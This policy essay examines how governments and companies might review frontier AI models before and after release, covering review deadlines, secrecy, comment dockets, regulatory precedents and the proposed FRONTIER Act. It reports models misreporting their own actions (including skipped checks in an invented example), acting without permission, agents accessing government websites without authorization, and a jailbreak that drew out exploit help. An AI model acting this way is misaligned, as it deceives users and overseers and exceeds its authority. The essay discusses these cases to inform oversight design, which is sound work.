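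The choice between 14 and 30 days is harder. Thirty days takes more than half of a typical lead, a serious loss for a company that waits alone. But the loss is smaller than the table shows if the review runs while the company is still testing and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and hardening GPT-5.6 before the preview. If officials had been testing the model during those weeks, their review would have delayed the model only by the time they needed afterwards.

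If every company waits equally long, none falls behind the others, and releases keep their usual spacing. Releases since June are consistent with this. Anthropic's four release intervals after Fable 5 were 45, 39, 21 and 48 days, while the four before it ranged from 42 to 111, so the order has not visibly slowed Anthropic down. This is weak evidence, though, because the public does not know which of those models went through review, and a constant delay would not change the intervals anyway.

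A developer can decline to take part in the review, models below the secret threshold are exempt, and open-weight models reportedly are too. Chinese developers have no reason to submit their models. The delay therefore falls mainly on the few American companies with the strongest closed models. These companies also have the most influence over the rules. Making the review mandatory would spread the delay more evenly among American companies, but it would not make foreign ones wait.

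Users lose something even when every company waits. OpenAI complained that government access of this kind "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Until the review ends, most people go without whatever the new model does better than the one they already have. That loss is modest when the new model is only slightly better, and larger when it can do something no earlier model could.

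Delay matters more for people who defend computer systems. They want to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a model that can exploit them, and open-weight models are especially useful to attackers because users can remove the safeguards. If the gap between closed and open-weight models is three months, a 30-day wait for the closed model leaves defenders a head start of about two months, and a 90-day wait leaves almost none. These figures are rough because Epoch AI's estimate is for general ability, and the gap in hacking skill may be different.

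The trusted-partner stage is meant to reduce this drawback by letting some defenders start early. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that agencies should help to get such tools. But the group that received GPT-5.6 first was small, and if companies nominate partners from their own customer lists, a rural hospital may not be on those lists.

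Longer reviews also need more reviewers. If all seven companies in Segreto's count had submitted every flagship model at the pace of early 2026, officials would have had about two reviews open at any time with a 14-day limit, four with a 30-day limit and eleven with a 90-day limit. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year, more than five times its current budget, to do the work Trump's AI action plan assigns it.

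### When the reviewer misses the deadline

Under Executive Order 14409, a company can release its model at any point, including when the time limit expires before the reviewer has finished. What happens to an unfinished review becomes important once a law makes review compulsory.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, came out on the day Trump signed the order. OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, but the blueprint doesn't specify its length. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

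On 18 June the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint. It treats the deadline as a central weakness, since the evaluation would have least effect when CAISI was busiest, and a model could be released because CAISI was short of staff, regardless of the model's dangers.

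Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI can evaluate two models at once, and companies submit four in the same week. Two models get a full evaluation, and unless CAISI finishes those early, the other two are released on day 30 with partial tests or none. This could happen without coordination, since companies often release models within days of each other. A company that expected a bad result might also answer CAISI's questions slowly.

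Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money for the number of models it must test, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. American merger law offers a model for the second option. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. If they need longer, they can demand more information, which extends the wait until a fixed time after the companies have supplied it. Officials who want to stop the merger must go to court.

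A similar rule for AI could let CAISI extend a review once, by perhaps 14 days, if it gave a reason. Days that the company spent answering questions would not count toward the deadline, so the company would gain nothing by answering slowly. The rule would need to limit extensions, because a reviewer that could extend the deadline repeatedly could block a model even if Congress had decided not to grant that power.

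A good argument for automatic release is that it stops officials from holding up a model indefinitely through neglect, or because the administration dislikes the company. Protect Democracy worries about that kind of favouritism. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a release is a legitimate aim, but thinks that losing any hard stop makes releases less safe. Publishing CAISI's warning afterwards would not undo a catastrophe that a model had helped someone cause. Khan contrasts automatic release with Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, which would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

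### Who benefits from the secrecy

Critics say the current arrangement favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from both left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

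The advantage is partly in planning. A company that has read the framework can judge whether its next model is likely to be covered, book the review and tell customers when to expect the product. A company that hasn't read it must decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. It can ask the government whether a particular model is covered, which helps, but it may already have set a launch date. The three companies that saw the draft also had a chance to change it, and the concession on A/B testing shows that the White House listened.

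Early access may matter even more, because partners can use a new model before their competitors can. The choice of partners therefore affects businesses well outside the AI industry. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objects on behalf of Protect Democracy that the executive branch is choosing which customers get the technology without oversight from Congress or the public.

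Critics also object that outsiders cannot correct mistakes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would see neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind a result. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials have told CAISI to pause public reports on its own model reviews while agencies carry out the order. If the benchmark leaves out an important kind of attack, independent researchers have no way to notice the gap until somebody uses that attack.

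The Fable case partly supports this criticism. The jailbreak that led to the export controls came from Amazon, which had access to the model, and there is no public evidence that official testers had found it. Amazon is not a typical outsider, since it hosts Claude models for its own customers. Still, a review that relies on a few official testers is likely to miss some flaws that other skilled users would find.

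The administration has answered some of these points. An official said it was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the guest list on 4 August supports this. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a spokeswoman, Liz Huston, describing the order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. The White House responds to the charge of secret licensing by saying that companies need no licence, and it now cites national security in response to the points about publication.

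The security argument is convincing for the benchmark. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities officials were looking for. The argument is much weaker for procedural rules, such as how a company applies, how long each stage lasts, who qualifies as a trusted partner and what happens when the company and the reviewers disagree. Companies without security clearances presumably need to know these rules to take part. The government says it cannot release any part of the seven pages, but it has given the public no way to check this.

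The release timetable is a reason to keep the review of each model short, but it doesn't explain the lack of public comment on the framework either. The framework applies to one covered model after another, and comment on it would not have delayed any of them. The order gave agencies only 60 days to write it, too little for a standard 60-day comment window, but they could have published it in August, begun using it at once and revised it after hearing objections. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's blueprint, which would let CAISI keep updating its standards but includes no notice and comment. A body that revises its own rules is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology, and in Khan's view "open public consultation is what keeps revision from sliding into capture".

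## Comment after release, with power to revise the decision

Companies could likewise release a model immediately, take comments for a fixed period, and change or withdraw it if the comments show that the safety finding was wrong. Nobody would have to wait for the model, and commenters could try it instead of reading about it. But users would be exposed to any danger while commenters were still looking for it.

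### The case for releasing first

The company would publish its safety documents on the day it released the model and accept public comments for perhaps 30 or 60 days. Its responses would be due some weeks after the comment period closed.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how fast people respond once they can use a model. Fortune (2026) reported that within hours, researchers, developers and policy experts were objecting on social media to a paragraph deep in the 319-page system card about limits on the model's capabilities. Within three days, Amazon had found the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension.

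Release also produces evidence that nobody could have had earlier, such as what people ask the model to do, which safeguards they get around, and how the model behaves inside other companies' software. The company that released the model sees most of this evidence first, so commenters could use it only if the company published some of it during the comment period, for example a count of the jailbreaks reported so far.

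The company's test results may improve too. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had changed several of the published benchmark results by the following evening. The change log of the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026) shows that on 22 September the company also revised its scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the tests. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

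If a 60-day comment window had opened at launch, the September correction would have arrived on day 19. Earlier comments on the health results would then have addressed figures that OpenAI no longer stood by. The docket would therefore need to keep the original document alongside a dated list of changes, and commenters would need extra time if a large correction came near the end of the window.

### Four procedures that act first

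American regulators already use several procedures in which a decision takes effect before anyone has commented on it, or without any comment at all.

The most general example of comment after a decision takes effect is the interim final rule. An agency uses the good-cause exception to issue a rule without proposing it first, asks for comments anyway, and may revise the rule afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no deadline for answering those comments. Temporary tax regulations are stricter, because section 7805(e) of the Internal Revenue Code requires the Treasury to issue the same text as a proposal. The temporary version expires after three years, so the Treasury cannot keep the rule indefinitely without addressing the comments.

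The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the good-cause exception for airworthiness directives, which order aircraft owners to correct an unsafe condition. If the danger is urgent, the FAA adopts the directive first and takes comments later. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to owners, who must comply once they receive it. But an airworthiness directive is a restriction, and the FAA skips prior comment to protect people sooner. This makes it a good precedent for suspending a dangerous model quickly and hearing objections afterwards, but a poor one for releasing a model quickly.

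Stock exchanges are a closer match, because they are private bodies changing their own rules. Under section 19(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, certain changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as the exchange files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes the change, takes comments, and has 60 days from the filing to suspend it. If it does, it must open proceedings to approve or reject the change. The statute bars courts from reviewing decisions made under this suspension power, so a commenter whom the SEC ignores has little recourse.

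Under section 5c(c) of the Commodity Exchange Act, a derivatives exchange can certify that its own new rule complies with the law. The rule then takes effect after 10 business days unless the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) stays it. The CFTC can stay a rule that raises novel or complex issues, is inadequately explained, or may conflict with the Act. The public gets a comment period only if the CFTC issues a stay.

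| Procedure | When the decision takes effect | Time for comment | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | On a date the agency chooses | The agency chooses | Revise the rule, with no general deadline |
| FAA directive without prior notice | Usually 15 days after publication; on receipt in an emergency | Usually 45 days | Amend the directive |
| Stock-exchange rule filed for immediate effect | On filing, though some changes cannot operate for 30 days | Usually 21 days | Suspend within 60 days of filing |
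| Self-certified derivatives rule | 10 business days after filing | None without a stay; at least 30 days with one | Stay for up to 90 days, then object or let the rule take effect |

An AI regulator could easily adapt the derivatives procedure. A company would certify that its model was safe and release it two weeks later unless the regulator found something new enough to justify a stay and a comment period. The regulator, not the company, would decide which models needed comment.

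The law lets stock exchanges put rule changes into effect immediately mostly when the changes involve fees or administrative matters, or are unlikely to harm investors. Exchanges generally need approval first for anything more serious. By that standard, a modest update such as GPT-5.1 would be a good candidate for comment after release, while the first model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not.

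### How often agencies answered late comments

Interim final rules provide the best evidence of what happens to comments that arrive after a decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without proposing them first (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2012).

GAO examined 123 of these major rules, including every one from 2007 onward. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them. For 26 of those, about a third, they had neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. The newest rules in the sample were about two years old when GAO published its findings, which is longer than GPT-5's entire time in the API.

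One of the 26 rules, which defined a pre-existing condition under the Affordable Care Act, drew 4,627 comments and no published response. Officials replied that 4,100 of the comments concerned a single aspect of the rule and that public comments had informed later guidance, according to The Hill's *Study*. That may be true, but without a published response the commenters had no way to check.

GAO also found that when agencies did respond, they often improved their rules. Late comments can therefore change a decision already in force. The finding doesn't show how often comments would lead to changes if every agency had to respond, because agencies may have been most likely to respond when they already wanted to make changes.

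The agencies had no legal duty to answer comments they had invited after issuing a rule. GAO recommended that the White House budget office issue guidance encouraging them to answer. The budget office disagreed that guidance would bring substantial benefits, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

AI companies have no such duty either, even when a senator asks the question. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to reconsider its release of GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, he was "still waiting for answers to key questions", according to a post reproduced on a news forum in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026).

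### Hosted models and downloaded weights

The main objection to comment after release is that nothing changes once a model is out. By then customers have built on it, the company is earning money from it, and the staff who could fix it are working on the next one.

A company has the technical means to revise its decision to release a hosted model, which runs on servers that the company controls or rents. It can add a filter, turn off a feature, limit who may use the model, go back to an earlier version (as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025), or withdraw the model completely.

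Fable 5 went through most of this process in 22 days. According to the law firm Steptoe, Amazon's jailbreak had got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how one could be exploited. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that users lost access by about 10 p.m. on the day of the export-control order. The model returned on 1 July with a new safety filter that the Commerce Department's AI testers had tried out. Anthropic had also agreed to search for security flaws in its own products, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

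So a company can find a problem, withdraw a model, change its safeguards and restore it before a 30-day comment period closes. But Anthropic acted because of a government order, and public criticism alone might not have been enough. Company officials also disputed the grounds for the order, saying the jailbreak was relatively simple, worked on other models too, and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. A docket would have given Anthropic a place to make that argument and outside researchers a chance to check it, provided that nobody published details of how the jailbreak worked.

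The case also shows why customers might fear a power to suspend models. They lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days over a flaw whose seriousness was disputed. A narrower measure, such as blocking certain security tasks until the new filter was ready, might have dealt with the jailbreak with much less disruption.

Models also stay in service long enough for such changes to matter. If OpenAI had accepted comments on GPT-5.1 for 30 days after release and taken another 30 days to answer them, the model would still have had 58 days left in ChatGPT.

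None of this applies to open-weight models. In July 2025, when OpenAI delayed its first open model in years, Sam Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Samaa TV, *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*).

A developer could avoid most of this problem by releasing in two steps. It would first offer the model as a hosted service, take comments for 30 or 60 days, answer them, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Commenters could test the real model while the developer could still withdraw it. People who need the weights themselves, such as researchers studying a model's internals or hospitals that cannot send data to an outside service, would wait about as long as under comment before release, but everyone else could use the model in the meantime.

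### OpenAI's halted release of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

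GPT-6.1 Astra had been due for release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes two ways the model had become worse. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to external tools even when that might be unsafe.

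OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization.

OpenAI stopped the model before outsiders could use it, so this was not a case of comment after release, but users could have found faults like these. People who give a model a long task can compare its report with what happened to their files and accounts, and thousands of users would do this on far more varied tasks than a company can test. Some would have discovered the faults by losing data, though, which is a good reason for a company not to leave known faults for commenters to find.

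The halt also gives some idea of how disruptive it is to stop a model. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the cancelled model, users waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than they would have under the October plan. When a company releases models this often, abandoning one version is not ruinous, but suspending a model that businesses already depend on would be more disruptive.

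Several academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but did not want to rely on companies to make such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make them. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

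### The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the US government suspend a model on safety grounds without the company's consent. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

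Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the model's development, its deployment or its use inside the company. It could also apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could choose a milder measure than the complete shutdown of Fable 5.

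The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

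If the developer used all 10 days and the Secretary all 30, the decision would come on day 40. The Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Anyone who violated an order that bound them would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day.

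A 45-day suspension would last most of the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed. The bill partly offsets these powers by making section 8 the only way federal officials, including the President, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the export-control order on Fable 5 had been based on such a risk, the bill would have entitled Anthropic to written reasons and a prompt hearing.

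The threshold is very high, however. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as giving weapons assistance that is not publicly available or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A comment showing that a model often misreports its own actions, or that a safeguard fails in Portuguese, would probably not meet this test. Amazon's jailbreak might not have met it either.

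Section 8 also has no public comment step. It would give the developer a named official, a hearing, deadlines and written reasons, which is most of what a commenter would want. Members of the public could submit incident reports through a separate confidential channel, but section 8 would not require the Secretary to act on them or reply. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

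For open-weight models, the power to revise the decision would come too late once the weights were public. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, but it would not clearly reach a stranger who had downloaded the model months earlier. The bill calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk when there is a "substantial modification", and it gives publishing a model's weights as one example. This suits a two-step release, because a developer that had only hosted a model might have to assess it again before letting people download it.

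In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What makes late comment count

Comment after release needs a deadline for answers and a penalty for companies that miss it. GAO's figures show how easily even public bodies leave invited comments unanswered when there is no penalty. The three-year limit on temporary tax regulations is a better model, although AI would need a much shorter limit. For instance, a company that had not answered the significant comments by day 60 might have to stop signing up new customers for the model until it did. Existing customers would keep their service, and the company would still have a strong reason to finish its answers.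 It could answer identical comments together, so 4,100 comments making the same point would need only one good reply.

Some comments, such as reports of a working jailbreak, need attention within hours or days and cannot wait until day 60. Someone has to judge how serious each jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company has begun developing a shared standard for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A comment procedure could use the same standard to decide which reports go to the decision-maker at once.

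A named person should have the power to revise the release decision. If the procedure is voluntary, this could be a senior executive who does not run the product and has authority to restrict it. The executive would still be judging the company's own work, so a law should give the final say to an official, as the stock-exchange procedure does. The official should also have to explain in writing any decision not to act on a serious objection. Otherwise commenters could object and see nothing happen, as people who write to the SEC can.

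The official would need the power to suspend or restrict a model on less extreme grounds than the FRONTIER Act's, such as clear evidence that an important claim in the safety finding was false. To give companies some certainty, this ordinary power could expire after a fixed time, leaving only the emergency power. The SEC's 60 days would be slightly too short, because if the company's answers were due on day 60, the official would have no time to read them. Day 75 would be more sensible.

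By day 75, the company would already have released its next model in 15 of the 18 intervals in the table of releases. An order therefore has to cover any successor with the same flaw. Otherwise, a company could respond to a serious objection by retiring the model early and moving its customers to a new one with the same flaw. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, because an order would normally cover new versions made by modifying the suspended model's weights.

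## Comment on a docket that stays open

A comment window that opens at release still closes early in a model's life, because businesses may keep using the model for a year or more. A customer who found a flaw in the fourth month would be too late to comment.

An open docket, also called a rolling docket, has no closing date. People comment whenever they find something, and the company answers on dates it has set in advance. The company can release a model without waiting for comments, and earlier comments still count after a newer model comes out. The illustrative design below borrows from two American regulators that already accept submissions at any time.

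### How the docket would work

The company would keep one file for each model family, meaning a group of models whose safety it defends with largely the same argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already allows for this kind of grouping, in which a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. The file would hold the safety documents, a dated list of versions, and every comment with its answer.

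Each comment would name the version the commenter used, the date they used it, and the claim in the safety document that the comment disputes. The date matters because companies sometimes change a released model or its safeguards without telling users. If the company logs every change in the file, it can work out exactly what the commenter was using.

When the company releases a successor, every unresolved comment would automatically carry over to the new model. To remove a comment, the company would have to repeat the commenter's test on the new model or explain why the comment no longer applies. Without this rule, a company that releases a model every six or seven weeks could dismiss most comments as out of date. The rule would also have to apply when the company starts a new model family. Otherwise, the company could clear all the comments by changing a product's name.

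The company would publish its answers every three months, covering all comments received by a cut-off date a few weeks earlier. It would also list the comments it had not yet answered and say why.

### Comments that need a faster answer

Some comments can't wait three months. The deadlines below are one possible set.

| What the comment shows | First response | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| A repeatable way to get seriously dangerous help from the model, or serious harm already under way | 24 hours | 7 days |
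| Good evidence that an important safety claim is false | 7 days | 30 days |
| A weak test, missing evidence or unclear reasoning | Next quarterly answers | Next quarterly answers |

A screener who doesn't work on the product would sort new comments within a day and choose the shorter deadline when in doubt. The screener would decide only how fast the company must respond, and the senior executive or official with the power to revise the release would decide whether to restrict the model. If a commenter thought the deadline was too long, an outside reviewer could shorten it.

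Details of a working attack would go into a confidential part of the file. The public entry would show that a report exists, which deadline applies and whether the company has met it.

### The FDA accepts comments at any time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance documents on how it interprets the rules on food, drugs and medical devices. They don't bind the agency or the companies it regulates. *Good guidance practices* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets anyone comment on any guidance at any time, or suggest that the FDA revise or withdraw it. The comments are public, and a revised document must identify the one it replaces, so readers can follow a point from one version to the next.

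However, the FDA promises only to revise guidance "when appropriate". The rule sets no deadline for considering a comment, and it doesn't require the FDA to reply or to count how many comments lead to revisions.

The FDA still relies on closing dates. Its *Guidances* page advises people to comment on a draft by the closing date if they want to be sure the agency considers their views before it starts on the final version. Later comments can affect only the next revision, according to *Tips for commenting on FDA Guidance Documents*, and nobody outside the agency knows when that will be. An AI company that copied this system could truthfully say it was always open to comments without ever answering one.

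### Petitions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The petition process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, is a closer precedent, because its petitions concern a particular company and ask for action. Under section 2.206 of the NRC's rules, any person can ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The petition must specify the action and the facts that support it. "Within a reasonable time", the director of the responsible office must either begin proceedings or explain the refusal in writing (eCFR, *Requests for action under this subpart*).

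The NRC's *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019) sets a timetable for these petitions. If a petition asks for immediate action, a review board meets as soon as possible and the office director decides. Otherwise, the board meets within three weeks to consider whether to accept the petition. The NRC aims to accept or reject it within 90 days and to issue a proposed decision within another 120 days. The petitioner and the plant's operator usually get two weeks to comment on the proposal, and the final decision should follow within 45 days.

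If each stage takes the full time allowed, the process lasts 269 days. Anthropic would release about six models in that time at its median pace, so an AI docket could not use these deadlines. But some of the NRC's other rules would work well for one. Staff screen out mass mailings and general opposition to nuclear power. They don't reopen an issue they have already resolved unless the petition brings significant new information or the earlier answer doesn't fit its facts. If they have already evaluated the problem, they can send the final decision with the letter accepting the petition. The NRC updates petitioners at least every 60 days and publishes its *Status Reports of 2.206 Petitions* every quarter.

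### How often petitions led to action

Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, counted 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC granted 95 at least in part, and denied another 51 but took some action on their subject. Together, these are 35 percent of the total. Ginsberg was speaking for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, according to the NRC's (2018) meeting agenda.

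A licensing board examined a similar count in 2012. NRC staff had given the board a list of 142 decisions, out of 387, in which a petition had led to action or the staff had already acted. The Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* said that in many of these cases, if not most, the action was "patently not substantive in character". The NRC had granted only two petitions in whole, and in one of those it had simply told a utility to file a report on how it was complying with a court ruling.

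Action also seems to have become rarer. If the two counts use the same definitions, the NRC made 25 more decisions between June 2012 and February 2018, and only four involved any action. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that the agency issued no orders on the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Since 38 is more than 25, the total of 412 probably leaves out petitions that staff rejected without a formal decision. In that case, the share of petitions that led to action is below 35 percent.

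Ginsberg argued that orders are a poor measure of success, partly because the NRC has often already found the same problem. An operator may also fix a fault before anyone orders it to. An AI docket should therefore record what the company changed after each comment, whether or not it formally accepted the comment.

Some petitioners told the Inspector General's auditors that the NRC could not be objective when the staff reviewing a petition had made the decision it challenged. Petitioners can't appeal a refusal, though the NRC's commissioners may review it on their own initiative within 25 days. An AI company would have an even stronger interest in defending its earlier judgment, so the design above gives commenters an outside reviewer. That reviewer should also be able to send back an answer that avoids the question.

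### Risk reports as answering dates

A company that publishes risk reports on a schedule already has dates on which it could answer comments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 committed Anthropic to a report every three to six months. Anthropic's changelog shows no change to that interval through version 3.3, in May. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

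These reports suit an open docket because they don't depend on a particular release. The first one Anthropic published under the new policy assessed catastrophic risk from the company's AI systems in general. In a report like that, a developer can answer comments on an old model that businesses still use, along with comments on its successors. The people who write the report are already reassessing the risks, so they are well placed to act on a good objection.

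The month or so between a report's cut-off date and its publication adds to the wait. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 nine days after that date.

With a one-month gap and a report every three months, a comment would wait about two and a half months on average and four at most. With a report every six months, the average would be four months and the maximum seven. At its median pace, Anthropic would release two or three models in four months, and four or five in seven. Three months is a reasonable interval for ordinary comments, but six is too long. The company could use updates between reports for urgent comments. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy refined its approach to such updates on the risks of individual models.

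Outside review could make the answers more credible. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports. It plans a review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party" once its models can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Since version 3.2, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested one for the August report. A reviewer who received the docket could check whether the company had answered the most serious comments, which would take much less work than looking for every possible weakness.

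Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company revised it four times in less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic could lengthen the interval as easily as it set it. The company does respond to some outside criticism. Readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, and Anthropic clarified both 37 days later. Neither change significantly affected the policy's substance, so they are weak evidence of how the company would treat a comment that threatened a release.

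### Comments and incident reports

A comment disputes part of a safety argument, while an incident report describes something that happened. Suppose a company claims that its model won't delete files without permission. A user who lost files this way could file an incident report. A researcher who noticed that the company tested the model only on tasks lasting a few minutes could submit a comment, even if the model had never deleted anything.

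California and New York have laws on incident reporting. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

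New York's RAISE Act created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that no standards exist for AI incidents and that the act gives some people an incentive not to report them. They recommend making reports easier to file.

These channels can't replace a docket, because the lost files would probably fall far short of a critical safety incident and the researcher has no incident to report at all. The channels are still needed alongside a docket, since someone who reports an injury may need confidentiality and officials may need to act before the public knows the details. The NRC makes a similar separation. It sends allegations of wrongdoing to a program that protects the identity of the person making them, while the rest of the petition stays public.

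If an incident contradicts a claim in the safety document, the company should correct the claim and add a docket entry that doesn't identify anyone.

### A flaw reported two versions late

In this invented example, a company releases a new version every 45 days. The company claims in its safety case that the models report their own actions accurately. A software firm that still uses version 1 gives it 20 coding tasks, each a day long. In six of them, the model reports running checks that it skipped. By the time the firm comments, the company has released version 3.

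| Day | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Version 1 comes out | Open the file |
| 45 | Version 2 comes out | Carry forward any open comments |
| 90 | Version 3 comes out | Carry forward any open comments |
| 100 | The firm submits its comment on version 1 | Acknowledge it |
| 101 | The screener gives it the 30-day deadline | Start repeating the test |
| 107 | First response | Publish early results for all three versions |
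| 130 | Full answer | Accept or reject the comment for each version, with reasons |
| 135 | Version 4 comes out | Publish the same test on version 4, or list the comment as open |
| 180 | Quarterly risk report | Correct the safety case and report on any fixes |

The company can't reply that version 1 is out of date. If it keeps models in its API for a year, as Anthropic typically has, businesses will be using version 1 for about another 260 days.

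Suppose the company finds the fault in seven of 20 tasks with version 1, five with version 2 and none with version 3. It would then have to warn the customers who use the first two versions, and either fix those versions or explain why it won't. It should also say why its own tests missed the fault. If no test lasted longer than an hour, the tests may have missed other faults for the same reason.

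The result for version 3 is encouraging but doesn't prove that the fault is gone. A model that misreported one task in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of reporting 20 tasks correctly. The comment should stay open for version 3 until the company has run more tasks or can show what removed the fault. The company can post its results for version 3 at any time, since the docket has no closing date.

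### Late comments, volume and old comments

People often write comments just before a deadline, so without one they might keep putting them off. The cut-off for each set of answers would serve as a recurring deadline. Anyone who missed it would wait another three months but would not lose the chance to be heard.

The company might also delay its answers. Even the NRC, a public body with written targets, was late with two of the proposed decisions in an auditors' sample, by 23 and 56 days. A public list of overdue answers would put some pressure on a company, and a law could add a penalty such as a ban on signing up new customers. If the docket were voluntary, nothing in the design would prevent the company from stopping its answers whenever the comments became inconvenient.

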